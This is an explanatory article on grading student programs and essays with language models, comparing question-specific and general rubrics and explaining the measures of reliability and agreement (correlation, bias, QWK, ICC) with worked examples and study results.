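# Question-specific rubrics for grading code and essays with language models

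## What is a question-specific rubric, and how is a model's grading judged?

Automated grading, the marking of student work by software, is much older than language models. In 1966 the American researcher Ellis Page predicted essay marks from surface features such as word count and punctuation, and programming courses have long run student code against test cases. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, teachers and researchers began to use large language models, which can mark essays and programs without training on work that people have already marked. Their instructions to the model usually include a rubric, which is a written list of what earns marks and how many.

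In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies that compared models' essay marks with people's, and found agreement ranging from none to nearly perfect. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) cites another review, of 49 studies, in which Emirtekin linked such differences to factors including the model, the wording of the instructions and the specificity of the rubric. Of these possible causes, the rubric is probably the easiest for a teacher to change.

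### An anagram problem and its rubric

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, a group at the Indian university BITS Pilani, collected 230 student programs, together with a rubric, a model solution and human marks for each problem. One problem, from the practice site GeeksforGeeks, asks for a Java function that takes two strings of lowercase letters and reports whether they are anagrams, as "act" and "tac" are. The rubric allows three routes to the answer, each worth 4 marks:

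- **One table of counts.** Set up a table with a zero for every letter (1 mark). Add one for each letter of the first string (1). Subtract one for each letter of the second (1). Return false if any count is not zero, and true otherwise (1).
- **Two tables of counts.** Set up a table for each string (1), fill the first (1), fill the second (1), and compare them (1).
- **Sorting.** Sort both strings (2), then return true only if the sorted strings are identical (2).

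One student's program returns false if the two strings differ in length. Otherwise it sets up an array of 256 counters. A single loop adds one to the counter for each letter of the first string and subtracts one from the counter for the letter at the same position in the second. A final loop checks for any counter that is not zero. The two markers, both final-year students, classified this as the one-table approach, wrote a sentence on each of the four steps, and gave each step its mark, for a total of 4 out of 4.

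The program needs its length check, but the check earned no points because no step in the rubric mentions it. Without it, the loop would stop at the end of the shorter first string, and the program would accept "act" and "tacs" as anagrams. A grader following the rubric might still give that version 4 out of 4 unless they read the phrase about each character of the second string strictly, so even a rubric this detailed requires some judgment.

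Each step earns its full marks or none, which makes partial credit simple. Another question in the dataset, from a university exam, asks students to read a list of cricket players from a file. The question has nine steps worth one mark each. One student wrote `new List<player>()`, which Java does not allow, because a List is only a specification and a program has to create a concrete kind of list. The markers withheld the first step's mark and gave the other eight. A grading system that relied on test cases would have given the whole method zero, because the code does not compile.

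### Kinds of rubric

The anagram rubric is question-specific. It names the steps that an answer to this problem must contain, so it can't be used for any other problem. A question-agnostic rubric has general criteria, and teachers reuse it across questions. A criterion is one thing the rubric scores, and its levels are the marks it can receive. For comparison, Pathak and colleagues took a question-agnostic rubric for code from earlier work by Tung Phung and colleagues. Out of 100 marks, it gives 10 for the program's format, 15 for its use of time, 15 for its use of memory, 30 for general correctness and 30 for correctness on edge cases (unusual inputs).

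That rubric doesn't mention letters, counting or sorting, so when the grader (the model doing the marking) applies it to the anagram program, it has to work out for itself what a correct solution looks like. The rubric also gives 40 of its 100 marks for format and efficiency, while the step list gives none for either. A student who sorts both strings gets full marks on the step list but could lose some for efficiency on the general rubric, since sorting long strings takes longer than counting their letters.

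Most essay rubrics are question-agnostic, meaning that markers can apply them to an essay on any topic. A well-known example is the 0 to 5 scale for essays by learners of English in *TOEFL iBT Writing Rubrics*, published by ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL test. An essay at level 5 addresses the topic effectively, is well organised and developed, and shows consistent command of the language with at most minor errors. At level 3, the explanations are only somewhat developed, the links between ideas may be hard to follow in places, and the vocabulary may be accurate but limited. An essay at level 1 has serious disorganisation, little or no detail, or frequent serious errors. Blank, copied and off-topic essays get 0.

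Rubrics vary in how specific they are to a question. ETS's 2025 *Writing Scoring Guide* has separate 0 to 5 scales for writing an email and for contributing to an academic discussion. The email scale includes social conventions such as politeness, which the discussion scale leaves out. It applies to every email question, but it does not list what a particular email should contain.

Rubrics also differ in how they divide the marks. Holistic scoring gives one overall mark, as the TOEFL scale does, while analytic scoring gives a mark for each criterion. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) reports that educational researchers consider a holistic rubric quicker to apply but an analytic one more useful to a student who wants to improve. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add an atomic kind, in which every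 criterion is a yes-or-no statement. The anagram steps are atomic in this sense, except that they carry different numbers of marks.

Whether a rubric is written for one question and how finely it is divided are separate choices. A holistic rubric can be question-specific, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used four of this kind, one for each of four sets of American school essays. In code grading, though, question-specific rubrics are usually also more finely divided. An experiment that replaces a five-part general rubric with a list of steps for each problem changes both, so if grading improves, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

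A rubric may also come with a reference answer, an official or model solution for the grader to compare with the student's. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, counts the official answer as part of the rubric, along with the criteria and levels where an exam board publishes them. Reference answers suit some questions better than others. The model solution to the anagram problem uses only one approach, and a correct program that uses another will look quite different, which is a good reason for the rubric to list three approaches. An opinion essay may have no official answer. Eight of the 24 Taiwanese exam questions that Lin studied had none, because the exam boards do not release answers for essays and translations.

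### What happens in one grading call

A grading call is one request to a model to mark one piece of work. Pathak and colleagues print their full grading prompt, the instructions sent to the model. They first cast the model as an expert evaluator for a university Java test, then tell it to consider only the logic of the code, treat syntax errors as correct, and infer what the student meant. The rest of the prompt contains the question, the whole rubric, the student's code, and the response from the compiler (the program that translates Java into a form a computer can run).

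The model must reply only in JSON, a plain-text format of labels and values that other software can read. For each method in the program and each line of the rubric, the reply contains the marks awarded and a comment. A short script outside the model then adds up the marks because, according to Pathak and colleagues, language models are unreliable at arithmetic. This also lets a teacher who disagrees with the marks for one line change them and get a new total without calling the model again.

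The script grades syntax separately by running the compiler and subtracting a fixed penalty for each error. If syntax is worth 5 marks and each error loses half a mark, a program with five errors gets 2.5. The student's final mark is the logic total plus the syntax mark.

When a rubric lists several routes, as the anagram rubric does, the group first makes a separate call just to decide which route the student took, because a sorting program would earn almost nothing if marked against the counting steps. The model replies with the route's name, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason. A second call marks the program against that route, with the model solution in the prompt. This call asks for a total as well as the separate marks, so the group did not always do the addition outside the model. Other versions send one line of the rubric per call, or make several calls and take a vote.

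A small instruction in the prompt can make the grader's score differ from the markers'. The markers took a mark off the cricket program for `new List<player>()`. A grader that followed the instruction to overlook syntax errors would award that mark and give the program 9, and the comparison with the markers would count it as lenient even though it had done as instructed.

Holistic essay grading is simpler because the model gives a single mark, with no points to add up. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) used a template that tells the model it is a rater for a high-stakes English exam, then gives the essay question, the essay, the scale and a line for the rating. One version of the scale was the full 375-word TOEFL text, and another was a 78-word summary, in which level 2 reads "Weak response with poor organization, insufficient examples, and frequent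 language errors." *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) asked the model for a whole number from 1 to 6 and a short rationale.

Models do not always reply in the required form, and how researchers handle malformed replies affects their results. Rangel and Davalos tried four ways of extracting a mark from a malformed reply and excluded the essays where all four failed, which came to 2% of essays for the model that agreed best with human markers. Sunkavalli changed any mark not on the scale to the nearest valid one. Lin points out that this can create agreement that was not there. If one grader gives 1.7 and another 2.3, rounding turns both into 2. In Lin's own data rounding altered one mark out of 3,456, so it did no harm, but a study with a coarser scale would need to check.

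### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same mark across different runs, graders or markers. A single model can give the same work different marks on different runs because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model graded 435 geometry exam scripts four times on 28 yes-or-no criteria. Between any two runs, a script's total out of 40 was the same in 67.5% of cases and differed by more than one mark in nearly a quarter.

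Models differ considerably in how consistently they grade. In a smaller experiment in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5 did so for 13.0%, and its totals for one student spanned 5 points. The gap may well be because GPT-4.1 could run at temperature 0, while the GPT-5 models could not go below 1. The exact figures matter little because the experiment had 23 students and OpenAI has since superseded the models.

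A model's grades can vary between runs even at temperature zero. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports six runs over 60 essay scripts at that setting, and no script got the same total in all six. The totals typically varied by about 3 marks out of 100, and a few varied by as much as 15. The ranking of the scripts stayed fairly stable between runs, but it had almost no relation to the human markers' ranking.

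So a grader can be consistent with itself and still disagree with people, which means a study has to measure agreement with human markers separately. Averaging repeated calls reduces random error, but not error that is the same on every call. Sunkavalli tested 12 models on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English, calling each model at least three times per essay. One or two calls were enough to make a model's marks repeatable, but averaging three did not make them as accurate as a human's. On three of the four English essay sets, the averaged marks were still further from a trained marker's marks than a second trained marker's were.

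Validity is how far a mark reflects the skill it is meant to measure. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) follows the American testing standards in tying validity to use, so the evidence has to support the intended interpretation of the marks. The anagram rubric is a reasonable measure of whether a student can devise an algorithm. It would be a bad measure of whether the student can write a program that runs, because the grader overlooks syntax errors, and it would still be a bad measure if the marks were perfectly repeatable.

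A grader can agree with human markers for a poor reason, so agreement alone does not establish validity. Rangel and Davalos predicted marks for school essays from length alone, using 100 marked essays to convert word counts into marks from 1 to 6. On the remaining essays, these predictions were closer to the human marks than those of any of the 18 open-weight models (models anyone can download) that they tested with a rubric alone. Better essays tend to be longer, but length would soon stop being a useful measure if students learned that it alone determined their marks.

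### The measures, worked on five marks

Suppose a teacher gives five essays the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Grader A gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is always one mark too low. Grader B gives them 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which is right for the middle essay, one mark too high for the two weakest and one mark too low for the two strongest.

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. In Pearson's version, 1 means that the marks lie exactly on a rising straight line, and Spearman's version does the same with the rank order of the marks. Grader A's correlation with the teacher is 1.00, because subtracting one from every mark leaves the line straight. Grader B's is 0.89. Correlation doesn't measure how severe a grader is. Sunkavalli found that the correlations between the 12 models' marks and human marks for the Portuguese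 essays all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest and the most generous model were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000.

**Bias** is the average of the machine mark minus the human mark, so a negative bias means the machine grades more harshly than the human. For Grader A it is −1. For Grader B the errors are +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1, which average to 0. Pathak and colleagues convert all marks to a scale from 0 to 1 before computing this average, which they call leniency, so Grader A's leniency is −0.2.

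Grader B's fault is called **score compression**. Marks bunch near the middle, so weak work gets too much and strong work too little. Measuring bias does not reveal it, because the two kinds of error cancel out. All 18 models that Rangel and Davalos ran on their full sample of 1,000 essays compressed their marks. Markers had given 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, and the models gave those marks 97% of the time. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that markers had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that markers had scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 compressed its marks even though its bias was almost zero, at −0.01.

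**Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) is the usual headline figure in essay grading. It measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrects for agreement by chance, and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so that a miss by two marks costs four times as much as a miss by one. The formula is

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}(h_e - m_e)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{e}\sum_{f}(h_e - m_f)^2}$$

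Here $n$ is the number of essays, $h_e$ is the human mark for essay $e$, and $m_e$ is the machine's mark. The top of the fraction is the average squared error. The bottom is the average squared difference over all pairings of a human mark with a machine mark, which is the error to expect if the machine's marks were randomly shuffled among the essays. Rangel and Davalos write an equivalent formula using tables of counts. A QWK of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

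Grader A is off by one on every essay, so its average squared error is 1. The chance figure is the average squared difference across all 25 pairings of the teacher's five marks with Grader A's five, which is 5. The QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Grader B has a smaller average squared error, 0.8, because it gets one essay right. But its marks are so close together that they would not be far off even if shuffled, so the chance figure is only 2.4. Its QWK is 1 − 0.8/2.4 = 0.67.

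**Intraclass correlation** (ICC) is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variation between essays}}{\text{variation between essays} + \text{variation between graders} + \text{what is left over}}$$

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means it makes no difference who marks the essays, and an ICC of 0 means the marks give no information about them. Researchers use the ICC to compare several graders, several runs of one grader, or a grader with a human marker. The ICC is 0.83 between the teacher and Grader A, and 0.71 between the teacher and Grader B.

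This version is the ICC for absolute agreement, and a grader's severity lowers it. The ICC for consistency leaves out the variation between graders, so a constant difference between them does not lower it. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure is a sign of bias. The example supports this. Grader A's ICC is 1.00 for consistency and 0.83 for agreement, while Grader B's is 0.67 for consistency and 0.71 for agreement, a small difference that comes from having only five essays.

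| | Grader A (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | Grader B (2, 3, 3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Essays with exactly the teacher's mark | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Essays within one mark of the teacher's | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Grader A is better by QWK, and Grader B is better by bias and exact matches. A also clears the 0.70 QWK that Rangel and Davalos cite as the requirement for using automated scores in practice, while B does not. Another common statistic, the share of essays within one mark, is the same for both. The effect on a student depends on how the marks are used. With a pass mark of 3, A fails the middle student, who should pass, and B passes the second-weakest, who should fail.

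Grader A's marks are also easier to correct than Grader B's. Adding 1 to all of Grader A's marks makes them match the teacher's exactly, while adding a constant to Grader B's only introduces a bias. Stretching Grader B's marks, so that 2 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 5, raises its QWK to 0.89. But the essays that the teacher marked 2, 3 and 4 all still have a 3, and because Grader B gave them the same mark, no adjustment to its marks can separate them. Reporting only the original QWK figures, 0.80 for Grader A and 0.67 for Grader B, would hide these differences.

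Another weakness of QWK and ICC is that they depend on the class as well as the grader. If the teacher's class had contained only the three middle essays, with marks of 2, 3 and 4, Grader A would still be exactly one mark too harsh, but its QWK would drop from 0.80 to 0.57, because a narrower range of marks makes chance agreement easier. Li and colleagues' scheme for describing QWK would then rate the grader "moderate" instead of "good". *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the distribution of scores among the known limits of QWK, so it reports two other measures as well.

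Lin found the same problem with ICC. Among six graders, the ICC was 0.466 on one group of exam questions and 0.953 on another, although the gap between the highest and lowest mark for the same answer was about the same in both, at 8% and 9% of full marks. The first ICC was lower because the answers in that group all received nearly the same mark, and the ICC depends on how much marks vary between answers. Comparing QWK or ICC values from different studies is therefore risky unless the spread of marks is similar.

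### The marks on the other side of the comparison

Correlation with a teacher, bias and QWK are all calculated as if the human mark were correct. Li and colleagues also used human marks as their benchmark, but warned that markers vary and disagree with each other. On the school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, the QWK between human markers was 0.745. People are also inconsistent when they mark the same work twice. Low agreement between a model and a human marker may therefore be the fault of either.

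The way a dataset's human marks were produced also limits what a comparison can show. The two final-year students who marked the BITS Pilani programs agreed on each mark together, so we can't know how often they would have differed working alone. The Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study each have one set of marks, with no record of who gave them. The learners' essays that Yoshida used were marked by experts on a five-point scale, but the published dataset gives only low, medium or high. Yoshida therefore had to convert the models' marks too, counting anything above 3 as high and anything below 3 as low, so confusing a 4 with a 5 no longer counts as an error.

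Lin tested graders without using human marks. Each grader received a blank answer sheet, which should get zero, and a sheet of the official answers, which should get nearly full marks. The blank sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. This is a good check on the two ends of the scale, but most students score somewhere in between, where a grader can still only be compared with human judgment.

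## Does a question-specific rubric make code grades more reliable?

The study that the anagram rubric comes from is also the most direct test of this question. Pathak and colleagues had language models mark the same student programs with a general rubric and with a question-specific one. The specific rubric brought the models' marks much closer to the human marks on a set of algorithm problems, but made almost no difference on a Java exam.

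The team measured agreement with human markers, and did not report how much a program's mark changed when the same model graded it again.

### Two sets of student programs

The Java exam came from a university course in object-oriented programming in autumn 2024. It had one question, worth 35 marks, in which students had to fill in seven methods (named blocks of code that each do one job), including one that read the cricket players from a file. The students got the outline of the program, some helper functions and a way to test their work, so they had few decisions to make beyond what went inside each method. From 350 submissions, the team drew 20 programs at random from each of four bands of marks (0 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 30 and 30 to 35), 80 in total.

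The algorithm set has 150 submissions to 25 problems from GeeksforGeeks, covering nine topics at three levels of difficulty. Each problem has three correct submissions, one that gives wrong answers, one that runs past the time limit and one that does not compile. The model solution for each problem came from the website's explanation of the answer.

### The graders they compared

In their main comparison, Pathak and colleagues had several model gradings vote on the mark, using models that included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If no mark had a majority, they took the rounded average. They borrowed the idea of an ensemble from CodEv, a 2024 system that combines several models' gradings under a general rubric, but they did not run CodEv itself.

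With the general rubric, the ensemble gave each method in the Java exam a score from 0 to 4, which the team then scaled to the marks available. A score of 3 on the nine-mark cricket method would become 6.75. With the specific rubric, the ensemble marked the listed steps. Both prompts included the model solution.

On the Java exam, the team also tested the grader that takes the whole question-specific rubric in one call and leaves syntax to a compiler. They compared only its logic marks with the human marks, because the human markers had also judged logic. A variant that sent one rubric line per call marked far more harshly than the human markers.

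The remaining methods served as baselines. CodeBERTScore measures how similar the student's program is to the model solution by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. CodeJudge has a language model analyse the code step by step, without a rubric, and then decide whether it is correct. Pathak and colleagues gave a method all its marks or none based on that verdict. Five-point marking is the 100-mark general rubric from Phung and colleagues' earlier work.

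| Method | Algorithm problems: correlation | Algorithm problems: binned kappa | Java exam: correlation | Java exam: binned kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.126 | 0.010 | 0.354 | 0.241 |
| CodeJudge, no rubric | 0.423 | 0.406 | 0.717 | 0.433 |
| Five-point marking, general rubric | 0.470 | 0.072 | 0.844 | 0.346 |
| Ensemble, general rubric | 0.562 | 0.156 | 0.904 | 0.512 |
| Ensemble, specific rubric | 0.825 | 0.646 | 0.900 | 0.545 |
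| Whole specific rubric, OpenAI model | not reported | not reported | 0.912 | 0.598 |
| Whole specific rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not reported | not reported | 0.840 | 0.572 |

The correlations are Pearson's. For binned kappa, the team sorted each set of marks into five groups by rank, then calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

On the algorithm problems, the specific rubric raised the ensemble's correlation with the markers from 0.562 to 0.825, its binned kappa from 0.156 to 0.646, and its ICC for absolute agreement from 0.525 to 0.820. The general rubric's marks were also too low by about 10% of the scale on average, while the specific rubric's average was almost exactly right.

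On the Java exam, the general and specific rubrics scored about the same (0.904 and 0.900). Binned kappa was only slightly higher with the specific rubric (0.545 versus 0.512), and the ensemble with the general rubric had the highest rank correlation of any method, at 0.909. Changing the model mattered more than changing the rubric. With the same specific rubric, the whole-rubric grader's correlation was 0.912 with an OpenAI model and 0.840 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pathak and colleagues conclude that specific rubrics significantly improve the assessment of logic, but their figures support this only for the algorithm problems.

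### Why the exam might show no gain

Pathak and colleagues think the difference comes from the number of valid ways to answer. An algorithm problem may have several, as the anagram problem does, but the model solution shows only one. The specific rubric lists the steps for each approach, while a grader with a general rubric has to judge the other approaches without guidance. Answers to the Java exam tend to look like the professor's solution because students filled in methods that the professor had already laid out. Both versions of the prompt included that solution, so the specific rubric added little.

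This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it directly. The team did not report grading the exam without the model solution, which would have shown whether the general rubric then did worse than the question-specific one.

The two sets also differ in ways unrelated to the number of valid approaches. Drawing 20 programs from each band of exam marks produced a sample with many very weak and many very strong programs. Almost any sensible grader can tell those apart, so correlations are high for all graders and one rubric has little room to beat another. Half of the algorithm submissions are correct, so many of their marks probably bunch at the top, and a grader's correlation drops a lot if it takes a mark or two off some correct programs.

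### How the design favours the specific rubric

The two markers used the question-specific rubric to produce the marks that both graders had to match. For example, the markers give 4 out of 4 to a student who sorts the letters in the anagram problem, but five-point marking might deduct 7 of its 15 marks for speed. The program then gets 93 out of 100, or 3.72 out of 4, and the comparison counts the 0.28 difference as the grader's error, even though the markers never considered speed. The general rubric may have measured something reasonable that the markers were not asked to reward.

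The comparison is still useful to a teacher who has already decided to use the step list, since it shows that a model can apply the list much as the markers did. It doesn't show that the step list measures programming ability better than the general rubric.

A third of the algorithm submissions either run too slowly or fail to compile. The anagram rubric has no marks for speed or for compiling, so a marker following it could give such a program full marks. A marker using a general rubric that includes correctness would probably give it a lower mark. Some of the gap between the two rubrics may therefore come from how the team chose the submissions.

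On the algorithm problems, the version with the question-specific rubric also made an extra call to identify the student's approach before grading. The version with the general rubric did not, because that rubric lists no approaches. The rise from 0.562 to 0.825 is therefore the combined effect of the specific rubric and the extra call, and the study gives no way to separate the two.

The binned kappa figures are harder to trust than the correlations because binning can put equal marks in different groups. When Pathak and colleagues illustrate their method by sorting the marks 3, 2, 4, 3, 1, 9, 6 and 7 into three groups, the two 3s are separated. This can happen often in the algorithm set, where 75 of the 150 submissions are correct. If all 75 got full marks, they would fill two and a half of the five groups, and which program went where would depend on how the software breaks ties. CodeJudge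 gives each program either full marks or none, so sorting its marks into five groups also separates programs with the same mark. Its kappa is still much higher than that of the ensemble with the general rubric (0.406 against 0.156), although its correlation is lower. This mismatch is a reason not to put much weight on the rise in kappa to 0.646.

There are no confidence intervals either. Fisher's transformation gives approximate intervals of 0.44 to 0.66 for the general rubric on the algorithm problems and 0.77 to 0.87 for the specific one. But this treats the 150 submissions as independent, although each group of six shares a problem and a rubric. In the worst case, six submissions to the same problem would carry no more information than one, so the effective sample would be 25 and the intervals would widen to 0.21 to 0.78 and 0.64 to 0.92, which overlap. The correct intervals are probably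 somewhere between these two sets. Comparing separate intervals is also a cautious test, since both rubrics were applied to the same programs. The gain on algorithm problems looks real, but its size is uncertain. The exam result is harder to generalize because it comes from one question in one course.

### A command-line exam with newer models

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. It uses 1,200 answers to a 16-question exam at the University of Vigo in Spain. The students had to write commands in bash, the language for controlling a Linux computer from the keyboard. Three instructors marked every answer independently, and their ICC was 0.949, so their marks are a solid standard for comparison.

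The instructors' rubric had a general part, which covered matters such as syntax and file paths, and a question-specific part, which listed acceptable answers, common mistakes and the marks to deduct for each mistake. The instructors had refined the rubric over several terms. Four models marked the answers with and without the rubric.

| Model | ICC, no rubric | ICC, with rubric | Average error, no rubric | Average error, with rubric |
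|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.184 | 0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.126 |

The errors are in marks per question, and questions were worth 0.25 to 1.25 marks. The rubric cut the average error by 25% to 31%, and even the weakest model with the rubric agreed with the instructors more closely than the strongest model without it. The models' errors were still much larger than the average difference between the instructors' marks, which was 0.028.

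A rubric can improve the average grade without improving decisions about individual students. With the rubric, GPT 5.2's average final grade rose from 4.84 to 5.40 out of 10, almost the same as the instructors' 5.41. But it failed 37.9% of students with the rubric and 45.9% without it, while the instructors failed 42.5%. Agreement also got worse as the questions became harder, even though the rubric covered every question.

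Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues did not test the general part of the rubric alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the question-specific part. They also describe the no-rubric version inconsistently. They write that they added the correct answer only in the rubric version, but the printed prompt for the no-rubric version includes it too. The gain comes from the rubric if the printed prompt is accurate, but from the rubric and the answer together if the text is accurate.

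The instructors also marked with the rubric that the models received, as in Pathak and colleagues' study. Some of the gain must come from the list of deductions, because no model could work out from the question alone how much these instructors take off for a missing option.

### When the rubric is too close to one solution

A question-specific rubric can also be too specific. *Beyond Unit Tests* describes a grader for machine-learning notebooks, which are documents that mix code, charts and written answers. One exercise asks students to remove one input from a model they have trained, justify the choice, retrain the model and explain the change. If the professor's solution removes the number of bedrooms from a model of house prices, a rubric based on that solution may require students to remove the same input, even though other choices are just as good.

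The system therefore writes a rubric from the solution, then makes a second model call to loosen it so that any well-justified choice earns the marks. Before any grading, a teacher checks the rubric, which took 15 to 30 minutes per assignment. The developers credit the loosening with better consistency but report no comparison with the original rubrics.

On one homework, two instructors and the system each marked 26 questions for five students. The instructors' marks agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, and the system's marks agreed with theirs at 0.87 and 0.84. The sample is tiny, and the instructors had also built the system. A larger comparison used 171 old submissions to nine lab assignments. Depending on the assignment, GPT-4.1's totals correlated with the staff's at 0.73 to 0.98, and its average error was about 4% to 20% of the available marks. Since one system with assignment-specific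 rubrics can vary this much, a result from a single exam, such as Pathak and colleagues' result on a Java question, is weak evidence of how accurate grading will be on another exam.

### Rubrics for code that models write

Researchers also use language models to judge code written by other models. Some of these studies have an advantage over classroom ones because they can check the judge against software tests instead of human marks. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models decide, without help, whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct, and even the best model was often wrong.

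*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written for individual software faults. The test set has 500 real faults from public software projects, each with hidden tests that a correct repair must pass. A coding model wrote 16 attempted repairs for each fault. To pick the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the project's code and wrote a checklist for the fault, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each item as met or not met, and the repair with the highest weighted share of items met was chosen.

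For repairs written by Qwen3-32B, the repair chosen with a rubric passed the tests for 40.6% of faults, against 37.1% when GPT-5 judged without one. Picking at random would have given 22.6%, and a perfect judge 51.4%. The rubric therefore raised the judge's share of the possible gain over random choice from about half to just under two thirds. For repairs written by a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder, the rubric raised the success rate from 50.2% to 54.2%.

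Raghavendra and colleagues' hidden tests do not depend on the rubric, so this gain cannot come from using the same rubric on both sides of the comparison. But the rubric had another advantage, because the model that wrote it had seen the project's code, while the judge without a rubric saw only the description of the bug and the attempted fix.

Another of their methods helps separate these effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project in the same way but wrote its own repair, and the judge scored each attempt by its similarity to that repair. This did worse than the judge without a rubric, at 35.0% and 49.6%, so seeing the project was not enough by itself. The result also fits Pathak and colleagues' explanation of their algorithm problems, because similarity to one solution is a poor guide when a fault has several good repairs.

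The rubrics also had faults. Some repairs passed all the tests but scored below 0.7 on their rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine the rubric items behind these low scores. It classed 54% as useful, often because the repair had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case, and 46% as of little use, for example because the item required one particular way of making the repair. GPT-5 was also the judge in the main experiment, so this is weaker evidence than a check by programmers would be.

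Criteria written for each task can also make a judge worse. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić et al., 2026) used a benchmark in which people had chosen between two programs written for the same request. Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched the human choice 60.4% of the time when it compared the two programs without criteria. Existing methods that write criteria for the task and then score each program separately did worse. Agreement rose to 66.3% only after the team had the model compare the programs directly on each criterion, discarded verdicts that changed when the programs swapped places, and added guidance drawn from earlier human choices.

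*RubricRAG* (2026), which was not limited to code, also compared general rubrics with specific ones and found a pattern similar to Pathak and colleagues' algorithm result. Rubrics that people had written for each request helped a judge tell good answers from bad ones better than coarser rubrics or no rubric did. Rubrics that models wrote without examples were usually generic and vague. This suggests that who writes the rubric matters, which is a problem for teachers who hope to have a model write it.

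General criteria can still work well for judging general qualities. The judge in *DevBench* (2026) scores pieces of code on just two scales, relevance to the surrounding code and helpfulness. Over 450 pieces of code, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average of three human scorers, and it disagreed with them by a large margin in 11% of cases. The scales don't list steps to check, but there may be no fixed set of steps for rating how useful a suggestion is.

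### Marking the same work again

There is less evidence on repeatability than on agreement with people. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding models, uses rubrics made of small criteria that the judge can decide one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times each and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 criteria. Different models agreed less. Over 1,306 criteria, kappa was 0.837 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 0.746 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

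The benchmark's developers credit the design of their criteria for this agreement, but they did not test a general rubric for comparison. A rubric with more criteria also gives the total mark more chances to change between runs, even when each criterion is easy to judge. If each criterion independently had a 99.2% chance of the same verdict in all five runs, an assignment with 26 criteria would have about an 81% chance of no change in any of them.

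### Does the gain hold with current models?

No published study appears to have used 2026 models to repeat Pathak and colleagues' comparison of general and specific rubrics on student code. The closest is the bash exam, where GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5 all did better with a rubric than without one. Those models are a generation behind the strongest ones but much newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

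Part of the gain may shrink as models improve. A rubric describes a correct answer, and stronger models can increasingly work that out alone. For example, a strong model may recognise all three valid approaches to an algorithm problem without a list. But a rubric also records how many marks the teacher gives each step and which mistakes the teacher forgives. A model can't infer these choices from programming ability alone, so this part of the gain should last.

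Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, give some evidence on how much detail a strong model needs. They graded 570 scripts from a 35-mark practical exam in computer vision (software that interprets images). Two people had independently marked each script, and their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. The full prompt for each question contained its rubric, the model solution, grading guidelines and a further breakdown of each item worth marks.

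Removing the breakdown hardly changed the average error. Gemini Flash-Lite's fell from 3.34 marks to 3.22, and Gemini 3 Flash's, tested on the first 100 students, rose from 1.23 to 1.25. Removing the model solution did more harm to both. The rubric itself stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment shows only that the finer breakdown added little to it, not how a general rubric would have performed.

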